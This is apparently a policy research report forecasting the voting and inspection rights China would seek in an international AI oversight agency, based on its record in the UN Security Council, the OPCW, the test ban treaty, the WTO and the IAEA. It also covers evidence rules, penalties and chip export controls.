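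China has asked for consensus when it expected to lose a vote. Under the AUKUS agreement, the United States and Britain plan to help Australia obtain nuclear-powered submarines, and the IAEA will have to work out how to monitor their fuel. The white paper says member states should discuss the arrangements thoroughly and decide "by consensus". Consensus would give every participating member, including China, a veto that it doesn't have under the Board's rules. China may sincerely fear that the deal will weaken the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, but its demand also shows that it doesn't always accept majority voting, even when an organisation's founding treaty provides for it.

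### Naming those responsible

The chemical weapons inspectors who went to Syria could at first say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate team working for the Security Council named the attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. Britain then proposed giving the task to the OPCW's own staff. In June 2018, OPCW members approved this by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two thirds. China voted against it, as did Russia, Iran and Syria.

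China argued that the Convention did not give the organisation the power to assign blame for attacks. When the new investigators reported, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that assigning blame had "already caused a serious confrontation" among the members. It called for due process and reliable evidence, and wanted the Executive Council to exercise its full authority over the investigation. Supporters of the change replied that attackers would go unpunished if inspectors could prove an attack had happened but could not say who was responsible.

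China had voted to create the earlier team in 2015, so it did not always oppose naming attackers. But China could influence that team's mandate in the Security Council and veto its renewal. A majority in the OPCW overrode China's objection and gave the staff a lasting new power. China may have voted against this because it had less control there, but its relations with Russia and Syria may explain the vote just as well, and one case is not enough to separate the two motives.

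One consequence of the change came in April 2021, when the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with China again opposed. A similar dispute could follow if an AI agency began by collecting facts and its members later asked the staff to decide who had broken the rules. China would have reason to want the founding treaty to define the limits of the staff's job and require a high voting threshold to change them.

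An early draft of the test ban treaty gave the Security Council a formal role in enforcing it. Negotiators removed that role, partly because many governments feared that the five permanent members would use their vetoes to protect themselves or their allies.

### How different was the United States?

Washington also became more cautious when inspectors might come to its own sites. In 1984 it proposed chemical weapons inspections "anytime, anywhere". Some observers thought it did so only because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, indicated that he was willing to agree. American defence and intelligence officials then worried about spying, and in July 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. Johnson reports that China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved of the new proposal, while Canada, France, Germany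 and the Netherlands opposed weakening the inspections.

The United States limited its obligations again after the talks. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security, and stops inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an American assessment from 2001, accused Washington of weakening the treaty by not fully meeting its obligations. The United States also excludes activities of direct national security significance from its IAEA safeguards, much as China does.

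| Issue | What China sought | What the United States sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a chemical challenge inspection | Probably approval by two thirds | "Anytime, anywhere" access, then a weaker procedure | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it |
| Starting a test ban inspection | 34 votes of 51, then three fifths | No more than a simple majority | 30 votes |
| National intelligence as evidence | None allowed | Any kind allowed | Allowed if lawfully obtained |
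| Talks before a test ban inspection | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Nuclear safeguards at home | Civilian sites that China lists | Sites without direct national security significance | Voluntary agreements |

Like China, Russia and Israel wanted the test ban treaty to require approval by two thirds of the Council for an inspection, and India and Pakistan wanted at least that. Israel, a close American partner, went further than China in some respects, asking for ten days of compulsory consultation and the right to exclude whole sites at the start. Governments with secret military programmes and hostile neighbours tended to want the same protections, whatever their political systems.

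The United States and China disagreed most over whether to admit evidence from national intelligence. The United States had by far the best satellites and sensors, so admitting such evidence gave it an advantage, and China would have been a likely target. Each side chose the rule that suited its capabilities, but China's position also reflected an old complaint about unequal power, which India, Pakistan and Iran shared.

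China and the United States have swapped positions on verification when it comes to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan for verifying compliance. China says it wants a binding agreement with an effective verification system, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has urged "some countries" to stop obstructing one. This is weak evidence of what China would accept in its own laboratories, because China can support verification in principle without having to agree on who could order an inspection or what the inspectors could see.

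## How well does the veto record predict China's conduct in other organisations?

China's Security Council vetoes are a poor guide to its conduct in the organisations it has founded or joined. Judging only by the vetoes, one would probably expect China to demand a veto of its own in these organisations, oppose outside monitoring and side with Russia. These expectations are most clearly wrong for the World Trade Organization (WTO), where China accepted binding rulings and more outside review than any other member.

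### Scoring the prediction

| Organisation or treaty | Demands its own veto | Opposes monitoring | Sides with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Wrong | Not tested, since it has no inspectors | Not tested |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Right | Not tested | Wrong |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Partly right |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Wrong for inspections, right for the treaty's start | Partly right | Partly right |
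| World Trade Organization | Wrong | Wrong at entry, partly right afterwards | Not tested, since Russia joined only in 2012 |

China has a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank because of its share of the capital. The United States can block changes to the World Bank's founding treaty for the same reason, so China's capital share would have predicted this veto better than its Security Council record would have. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, China cannot block an inspection on its own, but it can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

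China and Russia wanted the same voting rule for test ban inspections, and both opposed letting chemical weapons inspectors name attackers. But Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000, which China has never done, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank suspended its business with Russia in 2022 under a Chinese president.

The table overstates China's cooperation because it includes only bodies that China agreed to join. A forecaster who expected China to refuse intrusive rules would have correctly predicted that it would stay out of the International Criminal Court and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, attribute China's refusal to join the treaty to its army's wish to keep using mines, and add that the government distrusted the part campaign groups played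 in the negotiations.

China's vetoes, abstentions and speeches together would predict its conduct in other organisations better than its vetoes alone. China has often let the Council act under a narrow mandate, and it later insisted on a narrow reading of its duties in the WTO.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

China negotiated for fifteen years before it joined the WTO in December 2001. When one member accuses another of breaking the trade rules, a panel of experts decides the case. The panel's decision stands unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. China therefore cannot veto a ruling against itself.

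China also accepted WTO terms that applied to no other member. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, notes that countries that joined earlier had signed standard protocols of about two pages, while China's has eleven pages, nine annexes and 143 further paragraphs from a separate report. Qin finds seven areas in which China took on stricter duties than the WTO's agreements require. For example, it must answer questions about its trade rules from any person or company, normally within 30 days, and translate all its trade laws into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after they take effect. She thought China was "almost certain to breach" some of these terms.

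The protocol, printed in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), let other members restrict sudden increases in imports from China under special rules for twelve years. It also required the WTO to review China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year. China also had to undergo the general trade policy review that other members had every two to six years.

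China then made the special reviews much weaker. *Monitor With No Teeth* (2006), a law journal article on the first two years, describes how the United States proposed that China submit its information 90 days before a meeting and answer questions 30 days before. China replied that the protocol set no such deadlines and that China had no obligations beyond the text. It also refused to promise written answers to other governments. In the first year, its submissions to the sixteen reviewing bodies arrived on average three days before the meetings. Each body needed consensus to adopt its report, so the reports mostly listed documents and reproduced minutes.

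An AI agency could have the same trouble if its treaty gave it a right to information but set no deadlines. China might accept the duty to provide information and then resist every procedure that the treaty did not spell out.

China responded better to rulings. By October 2021 other members had brought 47 cases against it. Twelve disputes had been ruled on and concluded, and China took steps to comply in all of them, though only partly in one, which concerned the state's monopoly on importing books, music and films. China opened most of this trade to other companies but kept control of film imports, and agreed with the United States to let in more American films instead. It also kept its censorship, which the ruling had not required it to relax.

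Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, accepts that China has a strong record of changing its laws after losing WTO cases, but argues that new laws do not guarantee new behaviour. CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls China's compliance with rulings mixed in *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* The WTO process also favours governments that want to delay. Cases against China often took three years or more, and a losing country does not have to pay for the harm done in the meantime. AI changes quickly, so an agency that worked at this speed could find a violation long after it mattered.

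China accepted WTO rules written for it alone because it badly wanted secure access to foreign markets. Until China joined, the United States renewed its ordinary tariff rates for Chinese goods only one year at a time. China was then the sixth-largest trading nation and is now the largest, so it would be much less likely to accept such rules today. It is more willing to accept binding rulings that apply equally to everyone. After the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019, China joined the European Union and others in a substitute system for hearing appeals.

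### Twenty-two vetoes, about a dozen disputes

China's 22 known vetoes come from only about a dozen disputes, and ten of the vetoes concern Syria. China cast three vetoes on the same aid convoy programme within seven months, so these amount to little more than one decision. Treating every veto as separate evidence would give Syria too much weight and overestimate China's hostility to international bodies. Syria's government was fighting for survival, and few decisions about AI would put a government in that position.

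China's vetoes on Syria are probably misleading in the same way, because Russia led on them. China vetoed drafts renewing the aid convoys in 2020, but it abstained when Russia vetoed another renewal on 8 July 2022, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. It evidently had no fixed objection to renewal. An abstention beside a Russian veto can hide Chinese opposition, but China has not cast a veto alone since 1999, which suggests that the joint vetoes make it look readier to block than it is.

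Beijing inherited its Council veto, so the veto record is also weak evidence of whether China would make concessions to get a new one. In the test ban talks, where it had to bargain, China asked for a higher voting threshold rather than a veto. A forecaster who relied on the Council record would therefore overestimate the chance that China would insist on its own veto in an AI agency.

### Drafts that never reached a vote

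A permanent member can also stop a draft resolution by privately warning its sponsors of a veto. Security Council Report calls this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto and says that such threats prevented meaningful action on Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. It does not say which members made them. Its *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that these threats are hard to document because sponsors usually circulate a draft formally only when they expect it to pass.

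Some subjects may never reach a draft resolution. Nahory (2004), in *The Hidden Veto*, an essay for the campaign group Global Policy Forum, lists Tibet and Xinjiang among the conflicts the Council never discusses. She argues that elected members soon learn which subjects to avoid, so a permanent member may not need to make a threat.

Nahory exaggerates the permanent members' control over the agenda. She writes that they treat agenda decisions as open to a veto, but in 2006 the Council added Myanmar to its agenda over China's objection. Her list of ignored conflicts includes Sudan, but the Council passed a resolution on Darfur two months after she wrote. Her point about Tibet and Xinjiang is stronger, since no one has proposed Council measures against China over either.

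The Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, so any member can block a decision there more quietly than with a veto. For years China alone stopped one of them from listing Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group. In March 2019 the United States circulated a draft resolution on Azhar that would have forced China to defend its position in public. China dropped its objection on 1 May. The case suggests that China will block a decision alone when doing so attracts little attention, but is more reluctant to do so in an open vote.

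A forecaster who counts only formal vetoes underestimates how much China opposes and how often it acts without Russia, although sponsors raise the count when they force votes they expect to lose.

### When the inspectors come to China

Nearly all of China's vetoes concerned other countries' territory. Weiss and Wallace argue that the Communist Party is most rigid about Taiwan and about activity inside China's borders, including on the internet, and more flexible about peacekeeping and intervention elsewhere. If they are right, anyone relying on the Council record will underestimate how strongly China would resist intrusive inspections at home.

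China's conduct in disputes over its own maritime claims and laboratories supports the predictions drawn from its veto record. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In early 2021 the World Health Organization sent a team of foreign scientists to Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19 alongside Chinese scientists, on terms that Beijing had negotiated. The organisation's head later said the team had struggled to obtain raw data. In July he proposed further work that included audits of laboratories, and China refused.

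China can also protect itself without a veto. In October 2022 it defeated a proposal to debate Xinjiang in the UN Human Rights Council, where each member has one vote, by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

The main evidence on the other side is the hundreds of chemical weapons inspections that China has accepted, mostly at ordinary factories. Wuhan was different because the scientists who went there were looking for evidence that could embarrass the government. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre would be more like the chemical inspectors, while one investigating whether a Chinese laboratory had caused an AI accident would be more like the scientists in Wuhan.

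The veto record probably makes China look more attached to having its own veto than it would be in a new agency, and less worried about foreign access to its sites. These errors concern different demands, so they do not cancel out.

### Why China's conduct varies by issue

In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) looks separately at areas such as trade, military affairs, human rights, the environment and information. He concludes that China supports the existing order in some areas, opposes it in others and partly supports it in the rest. He argues that it is a mistake to ask whether China supports or opposes a single American-led order.

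Johnston's approach predicts that China would have no single attitude to an AI agency. China might welcome common technical standards that helped its companies sell abroad, might bargain over limits on military AI, and might oppose rules that protected free expression. But one decision can fall into several issue areas. Inspecting a large data centre could involve trade secrets, military work and censorship at once, and Johnston's categories alone do not show which concern would matter most to Beijing.

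Kastner, Pearson and Rector explain the variation by China's bargaining position. In their account, this depends on how well China could do without an agreement, which they call its outside options, and on whether the agreement could work without China. If its outside options are poor, China invests in cooperation. If they are good and others can manage without it, China free-rides on their efforts. If they are good and others need China, it threatens to withhold its support until it wins concessions, which the scholars call hold-up. The Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020), which summarises their later book, adds that the established powers' outside options matter.

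China's strategy can change within one issue. The book's chapter titles (listed by the bookseller Akademika, 2020) describe a move from hold-up to investment on climate change and from acceptance to hold-up on global finance. The theory also fits two of the cases above. China accepted harsh terms to join the WTO, which already worked without it and for which it had no good substitute. It held out for concessions on the test ban treaty, which needed its participation.

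For an agency meant to control the most advanced AI, the theory predicts hold-up, in which China would join the negotiations but delay agreement to win concessions, perhaps including easier access to advanced chips. It would have this leverage because the agency would achieve little without China, and because China has alternatives in WAICO and its direct talks with Washington. Wang and Sampson (2021), in *China’s approach to global economic governance*, find that China keeps similar alternatives open in trade and development finance, where it combines work in multilateral bodies with bilateral and regional deals. China would invest more in the agency if its leaders came to fear an AI disaster that they could not prevent alone, because having no agreement would then look worse.

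The theory is less accurate about AI training and technical help. Other countries could provide these without China, so the theory predicts that China will free-ride, but China founded WAICO and will probably pay much of its cost. China's wish to lead developing countries seems to matter more here than the theory implies.

Weiss and Wallace explain China's conduct by its domestic politics. They expect the government to be least flexible on issues that are central to its survival, which they connect with nationalism, economic growth and public safety. They also expect it to have more trouble carrying out agreements that divide powerful groups at home.

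AI affects growth, safety and national pride, so their theory predicts that China will bargain hard over anything that might weaken the party's control. It also predicts uneven compliance, because AI companies, the security services and local governments that want new data centres have different interests, and some would gain by evading limits that Beijing had accepted.

China's climate policy shows how such a position can change. At the Copenhagen talks in 2009, China put growth first and resisted binding emissions limits. Public anger about smog then grew, especially after the American embassy in Beijing published pollution readings far worse than the city's own. In 2014 Xi promised President Obama that China's emissions would stop growing by 2030. When the economy came under pressure in 2018, the government loosened its controls on industrial pollution. By analogy, a serious AI accident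 in China could make Beijing more willing to accept oversight, and a later economic slowdown could reverse the change.

The two theories differ most on whether China would trade access to its data centres for something it wanted. Kastner and his colleagues treat resistance largely as a way to get more in return, so a good enough offer should succeed. Weiss and Wallace think China can concede on one central issue to gain on another, but not if the concession threatens the party's hold on power. The WTO case over books and films fits Weiss and Wallace's view slightly better, because China gave up most of an import monopoly but kept its censorship. An offer of advanced chips might therefore get inspectors access to a data centre's hardware, but probably not to a model's political filters.

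## What decision rights would China probably seek in an AI agency?

China would probably ask for consensus on most of an AI agency's important decisions and then settle for high voting thresholds. It could accept not having a veto of its own, as it does in the weapons inspection treaties, if a narrow majority could not send inspectors to Chinese data centres. It would probably concede least on Taiwan and on penalties.

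Beijing has published no voting rules for an agency with inspectors, so these forecasts are inferences from what China has accepted and refused elsewhere. They apply to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with a 35-member board, its own inspectors, and both China and the United States as members. If the agency could only train officials and give advice, China would probably accept WAICO's rule for nearly everything, which is consensus where possible and a two-thirds majority otherwise.

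The confidence levels apply to the opening demand. High means a probability of at least 80 percent, and medium means 60 to 80 percent. The fallback, which is the weakest arrangement that China would probably still sign, is less certain because it depends on what other governments offer in return.

| Decision | Opening demand | Likely fallback | Confidence | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
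| Membership and Taiwan | Open to all states, without Taiwan | Inspections in Taiwan under a separate agreement | High | China signs a treaty with Taiwan as an equal member |
| Board seat | A guaranteed seat | Seats for the countries most advanced in AI | High | China agrees to stand for election every term |
| Standards | Consensus, and no duty to adopt them | Two-thirds vote, with a right to opt out | High | China accepts binding standards by simple majority |
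| Budget | Consensus | Two-thirds vote | Medium | China proposes a simple majority |
| Choice of head | Consensus | Two-thirds vote, with senior posts for Chinese staff | Medium | China proposes a simple majority |
| Routine monitoring | Only civilian sites that China lists | All large civilian data centres, with limits on what inspectors see | Medium | China opens military sites, or refuses all foreign visits |
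| Challenge inspections | Two thirds of the whole board, after consultations | Three fifths of the whole board | Medium | China accepts a red-light rule, or refuses to join without a veto |
| Foreign intelligence | Not admissible | Admissible once the agency's staff have checked it | High | China offers at the outset to admit it |
| Finding of violation | Consensus in the board | Two-thirds vote in the board | Medium | China lets the staff name violators |
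| Penalties | Only through the Security Council | The board may also withdraw the agency's own benefits | High | China accepts automatic sanctions on itself |
| Chips and technology | No export controls between members | Chip sales to monitored data centres | Medium | China leaves chip controls out of the talks |
| Amendments | Consensus | Two-thirds vote, binding only on states that ratify | Medium | China agrees that a majority may change its duties against its will |

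### Membership, Taiwan and a board seat

China would prefer an agency that any state could join to a small group led by Washington. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* quotes a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO with an American approach of export controls and exclusive groups. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* reports that in November 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated China's call for international cooperation on AI.

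Beijing would therefore at first receive OpenAI's idea of a body led by the United States poorly, even with China as a member. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to start such a body, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China would more readily join an agency within the UN, or an independent one that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, as WAICO does.

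Taiwan is the exception to open membership. This forecast has the strongest evidence of any in the table, because China cast two lone vetoes over Taiwan in the 1990s. But an agency that tracked AI chips could hardly leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

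Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades. It also let Taiwan join the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a "separate customs territory", which avoids calling it a state. Beijing has been less tolerant where it could later withdraw its consent. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then lost its invitation after voters elected a government that Beijing distrusted. An AI agency would need a lasting agreement with Taiwan, because a yearly invitation would let China interrupt the monitoring of chip factories whenever relations worsened.

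China could expect a seat on any board that reserved places for the leading AI countries. Its foreign ministry already describes China and the United States as leading AI powers that need to work together, according to Zhu (2026). A permanent seat for China by name would fit poorly with its speeches about the equality of states, so it would probably accept a general criterion that it was sure to meet. Rivals would find it harder to object to a measure such as total computing power than to a choice made by the board itself, which is how the IAEA Board selects the most advanced countries.

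### Standards, budget and the choice of a head

A right to opt out of technical standards would protect China almost as well as a veto over them. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, describes one such system in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization can depart from a standard but must notify the organisation of the difference. Huang credits this openness with nearly universal adoption. China could accept a two-thirds vote on safety tests under such a rule, because it could opt out if it lost.

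An opt-out would not work for a limit on the size of training runs, because exempting even one country would defeat the purpose. China would probably want each limit in a separate agreement that bound only the states that ratified it. Huang's design works this way, with a general treaty first and more specific protocols later.

A consensus rule would not always let China stop other members from acting. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation decides by consensus, yet its leaders have issued a declaration on AI that names only nine of the ten members, without India, in the text given in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Similarly, if China blocked a standard in the agency, the United States and its allies could still adopt it among themselves.

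China already belongs to ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. According to Forethought, ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, the head, new members and amendments, so China can block any of these decisions. But ITER has only seven members, and China has accepted a two-thirds vote on the budget in the far larger IAEA.

Control of the budget can also limit inspections without anyone voting against them. An agency with a legal right to enter data centres would find little if it could not pay enough engineers. China and Russia have already used UN budget talks to try to cut human rights posts. On a 35-member board that needed a two-thirds majority to pass a budget, China and eleven partners could block any budget that paid for more inspectors than they wanted.

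Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the Executive Council's members, at first only China and the United States, would fund the whole regular budget. China would gain a veto over spending but might have to pay half the budget, compared with about a fifth of the UN's.

The agency's head would influence which sites inspectors visited and how bluntly they reported. China can be stubborn about such appointments, and in 1981 it repeatedly vetoed a third term for UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim. But it has also accepted elections that it could lose. In 2020 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN's patent and copyright agency. Members chose a Singaporean, and China stayed in the organisation. It would probably accept a similar election in an AI agency if twelve votes could block a candidate.

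### Routine visits to data centres

China would probably admit inspectors to declared civilian data centres if they counted equipment and did not examine the models. Inspectors have made hundreds of visits to Chinese chemical plants, which supports this forecast. But China's nuclear safeguards cover only the sites it lists, which suggests that it would offer less at first.

Some Chinese experts want outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that would not reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is close to the fallback in the table. Official statements are vaguer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a call for early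 warning and for testing AI throughout its life, but this does not mean China would let foreigners do the testing.

Even the head of China's Ministry of State Security, which hunts foreign spies, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But his ministry would have the strongest reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from sensitive computers.

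*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that tools for monitoring chips remotely are not yet reliable enough for a treaty. These tools, which might seem less intrusive than visits, would have chips record how a company used them and send the agency proof that it had stayed within the rules. China might also distrust the tools if American companies made them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over suspected back doors in its products.

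Scher and colleagues propose much more than counting chips. A company planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would have to hand over its code and give the agency's staff supervised access to its data. Sixteen powerful Nvidia chips could finish a run of that size in about a week. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

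China would probably reject this, because the data and code could reveal what its government tells companies to censor. American companies would object to needing a Chinese official's signature for training runs far smaller than those behind their current products.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its approach partly on the IAEA, which checks whether a government's declarations are correct and complete. Visits to declared data centres mainly show whether a declaration is correct. To check whether it is complete, inspectors must sometimes visit undeclared sites, and China has been much more cautious about such visits.

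### How many votes would stop an inspection in China?

Suppose the United States asks the board to inspect a data centre in China within days. All 35 members vote, including China and the United States. The votes that China needs to stop the inspection, counting its own, depend on the rule:

| Rule | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Partners China needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent-member veto | 1 | 0 |
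| Two-thirds green-light rule | 12 | 11 |
| Three-fifths green-light rule | 15 | 14 |
| Simple-majority green-light rule | 18 | 17 |
| Three-quarters red-light rule | 27 | 26 |

The inspection needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 of 35 votes, so twelve members can defeat it. Under the red-light rule, China would need a three-quarters majority, or 27 votes, to block it. If the agency also barred the accuser and the accused from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, those 27 votes would have to come from the other 33 members.

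The number of governments voting with China has varied widely. In 2022, 19 of the 47 members of the UN Human Rights Council voted against debating Xinjiang. The same share of a 35-member board would be about fourteen votes, enough to block an inspection if approval required two-thirds of the board but one too few if it required three-fifths. On the IAEA's Board, only two members joined China in opposing the June 2025 finding against Iran. China would probably get more support when defending itself than it got when defending Iran, because many governments trade heavily with China.

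Abstentions could matter as much as the threshold. The vote on Iran was 19 to 3, with eleven members abstaining and two not voting. An inspection with that result would fall five votes short if the rule required two thirds of the whole board, but it would pass easily if the rule required two thirds of those voting yes or no, as WAICO's does. China should therefore care a great deal about whether the treaty counts all members or only yes and no votes. If it counts all members, governments that did not want to offend either Beijing or Washington could help China by abstaining.

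In the nuclear test ban talks, China wanted inspections to require the votes of two thirds of the whole council, and settled for slightly less than three fifths. The forecast for challenge inspections rests mainly on this single precedent, and China is far stronger now. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that China would refuse to join without either its own veto or a consensus rule that gave every board member one. The chance would be higher if the agency could inspect military data centres.

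### The same vote over an American site

If China asked for an inspection of a data centre in Texas, the United States would need the same numbers of votes to stop it, but from different governments. A board like the IAEA's would probably include a dozen or more American allies, so the United States could block the inspection under a two-thirds rule if those allies voted with it. The rule would therefore protect the United States somewhat better than China.

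American allies do not always follow Washington on AI. The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reports that the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. The American representative said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies". An advisory panel is much less intrusive than an inspection, and allies might be more likely to back the United States if the vote were about inspecting an American data centre. Even so, the United States could easily be the one to demand a veto, and China would then almost certainly demand one too.

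With a veto, the United States could protect its companies' secrets and its military projects even if every ally voted against it. If the veto covered all sites, it could also stop inspections in allied countries. But China would have a veto too, so the United States could not have a Chinese site inspected against Beijing's wishes, and being able to do that would probably be one of its main reasons for joining.

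The agency would lose most of its power to deter cheating by the two countries that build the most advanced AI. It could still make surprise visits elsewhere, but other governments might refuse duties that the two strongest members could opt out of. If Washington or Beijing suspected the other of cheating, it would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and it might speed up its AI work as a precaution. A veto that covered all sites would do even more damage, because China could use it to block visits to a data centre that a Chinese company ran in a partner country.

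A treaty could give the leading countries extra weight without giving each a veto. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, requires support from several groups of states for important decisions. An AI agency could similarly require a majority of the whole board and a separate majority among, for example, the five countries with the most computing power. China would then need two partners from that group to block an inspection. But the United States has never joined the Seabed Authority, and Forethought suggests the lack of weighted voting was one reason.

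Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s, used another compromise. According to Forethought, important decisions needed American votes and some European support, but after 60 days the United States could proceed without the Europeans. A blocking right that expires might work for budgets or standards. It would work poorly for inspections, because a company could delete a model or move it to another country long before the 60 days were up.

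### Foreign intelligence and findings of violation

China would object to inspections based on American intelligence, as it did in the test ban talks. A complete ban on such inspections would leave the agency much weaker. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the IAEA discovered secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence agencies and informants. An agency that relied only on its own instruments might never find a hidden data centre.

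China has signed a treaty that admits evidence gathered by individual countries, so it might accept such evidence in an AI agency if the agency's staff had to check it before the board voted. For example, the staff could compare an American satellite photograph with electricity records and ask China for an explanation. China would probably want its own experts among the people checking.

Scher and colleagues propose a bargain based on equal access. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence and promise not to interfere with the other's lawful monitoring, and the agency would give both governments everything it collected, unfiltered. China would learn a great deal about American data centres, which might make it more willing to reveal its own. Their draft also requires members to offer asylum to informants and their families, which Beijing would find much harder to accept.

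Even without a veto over inspections, China could use several other protections in the draft. No country would receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Executive Council raised the limit. Inspectors would need the accused government's approval. In return, that government would have only 24 hours to let them in, while foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

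China would probably want an AI agency's staff to report only what they had seen, leaving the board to decide whether it amounted to a violation. It voted against letting the chemical weapons organisation's staff name attackers, and a formal finding of guilt is more dangerous to a government than the facts inspectors report. Under a consensus rule, China or the United States could block any finding against itself. Under a two-thirds rule, China would need eleven partners to block one.

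### Penalties and the Security Council

If an AI agency copied the IAEA's rule and reported violations to the Security Council, China would already have a veto over enforcement. Even if the board found, by 30 votes to 5, that China had let a company train a banned model, China could block UN sanctions. China might therefore not need a veto inside the agency, at least over penalties.

China's opponents would get only limited help from the UN Charter. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force. China could therefore vote on such measures against itself.

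*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that states with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. The warning is right about sanctions but too strong about referral at the IAEA, where a majority of the Board can refer a case despite China's objection. An AI agency could threaten India, Japan or Germany with Council sanctions, but not any of the five permanent members. Its strongest penalties would work mainly against countries with less advanced AI than the United States and China.

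The United States would get the same protection and could extend it to allies such as Israel or Japan. Referral to the Council is therefore one of the few arrangements both Washington and Beijing might like. It would also fit China's argument that the UN should have the central role. Many other governments would object, as they did when negotiators considered giving the Council a formal role in enforcing the test ban.

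China's Council veto still could not stop the board from approving an inspection or publishing a finding. Nor could it stop the United States and its allies from using that finding to justify their own sanctions, which have often hurt Chinese technology companies more than any UN measure. Referral to the Council would therefore make China less worried about the agency's rules on penalties, but not much less worried about inspections.

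China would also want to rule out automatic penalties like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. If an AI treaty used the same mechanism against China, China could not block the penalties with its Security Council veto.

China would probably object even more strongly to a provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues that lets a government act without the Executive Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The government could respond with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council would review the action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States could bomb a Chinese data centre and then block a ruling that the attack was unjustified. China could do the same to the United States. After Libya, Beijing is unlikely to accept a treaty that lets individual governments decide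 when to use force.

### Chips and technology

China would probably try to make access to advanced chips part of any bargain over inspections. American export controls already deny it the best chips, and people who want China to cooperate on AI safety often want to keep those controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a September 2026 essay that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep blocking sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay.

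The main decision right at stake is who may cut off a country's access to technology. The United States now decides on its own which chips American companies may sell to China. China would want members to trade freely unless the agency's board had found a violation, so that American officials could not block sales unilaterally. It pursued this principle in 2021, when the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution against excessive restrictions on technology exports for peaceful purposes, over the opposition of the United States and many of its allies.

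Washington is unlikely to hand its export controls to an international board. It is easier to imagine a limited exchange in which American companies sell advanced chips to Chinese data centres that the agency monitors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and the agency would have to approve every transfer, with at least 14 days' notice. But China could not use the chips to train models above the treaty's limits, which would make them less valuable to a country trying to catch up.

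Confidence in this forecast is only medium because China may want American chips less than it used to. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. If those chipmakers catch up, Beijing could drop the demand, and Washington would lose one of its best offers in return for inspections.

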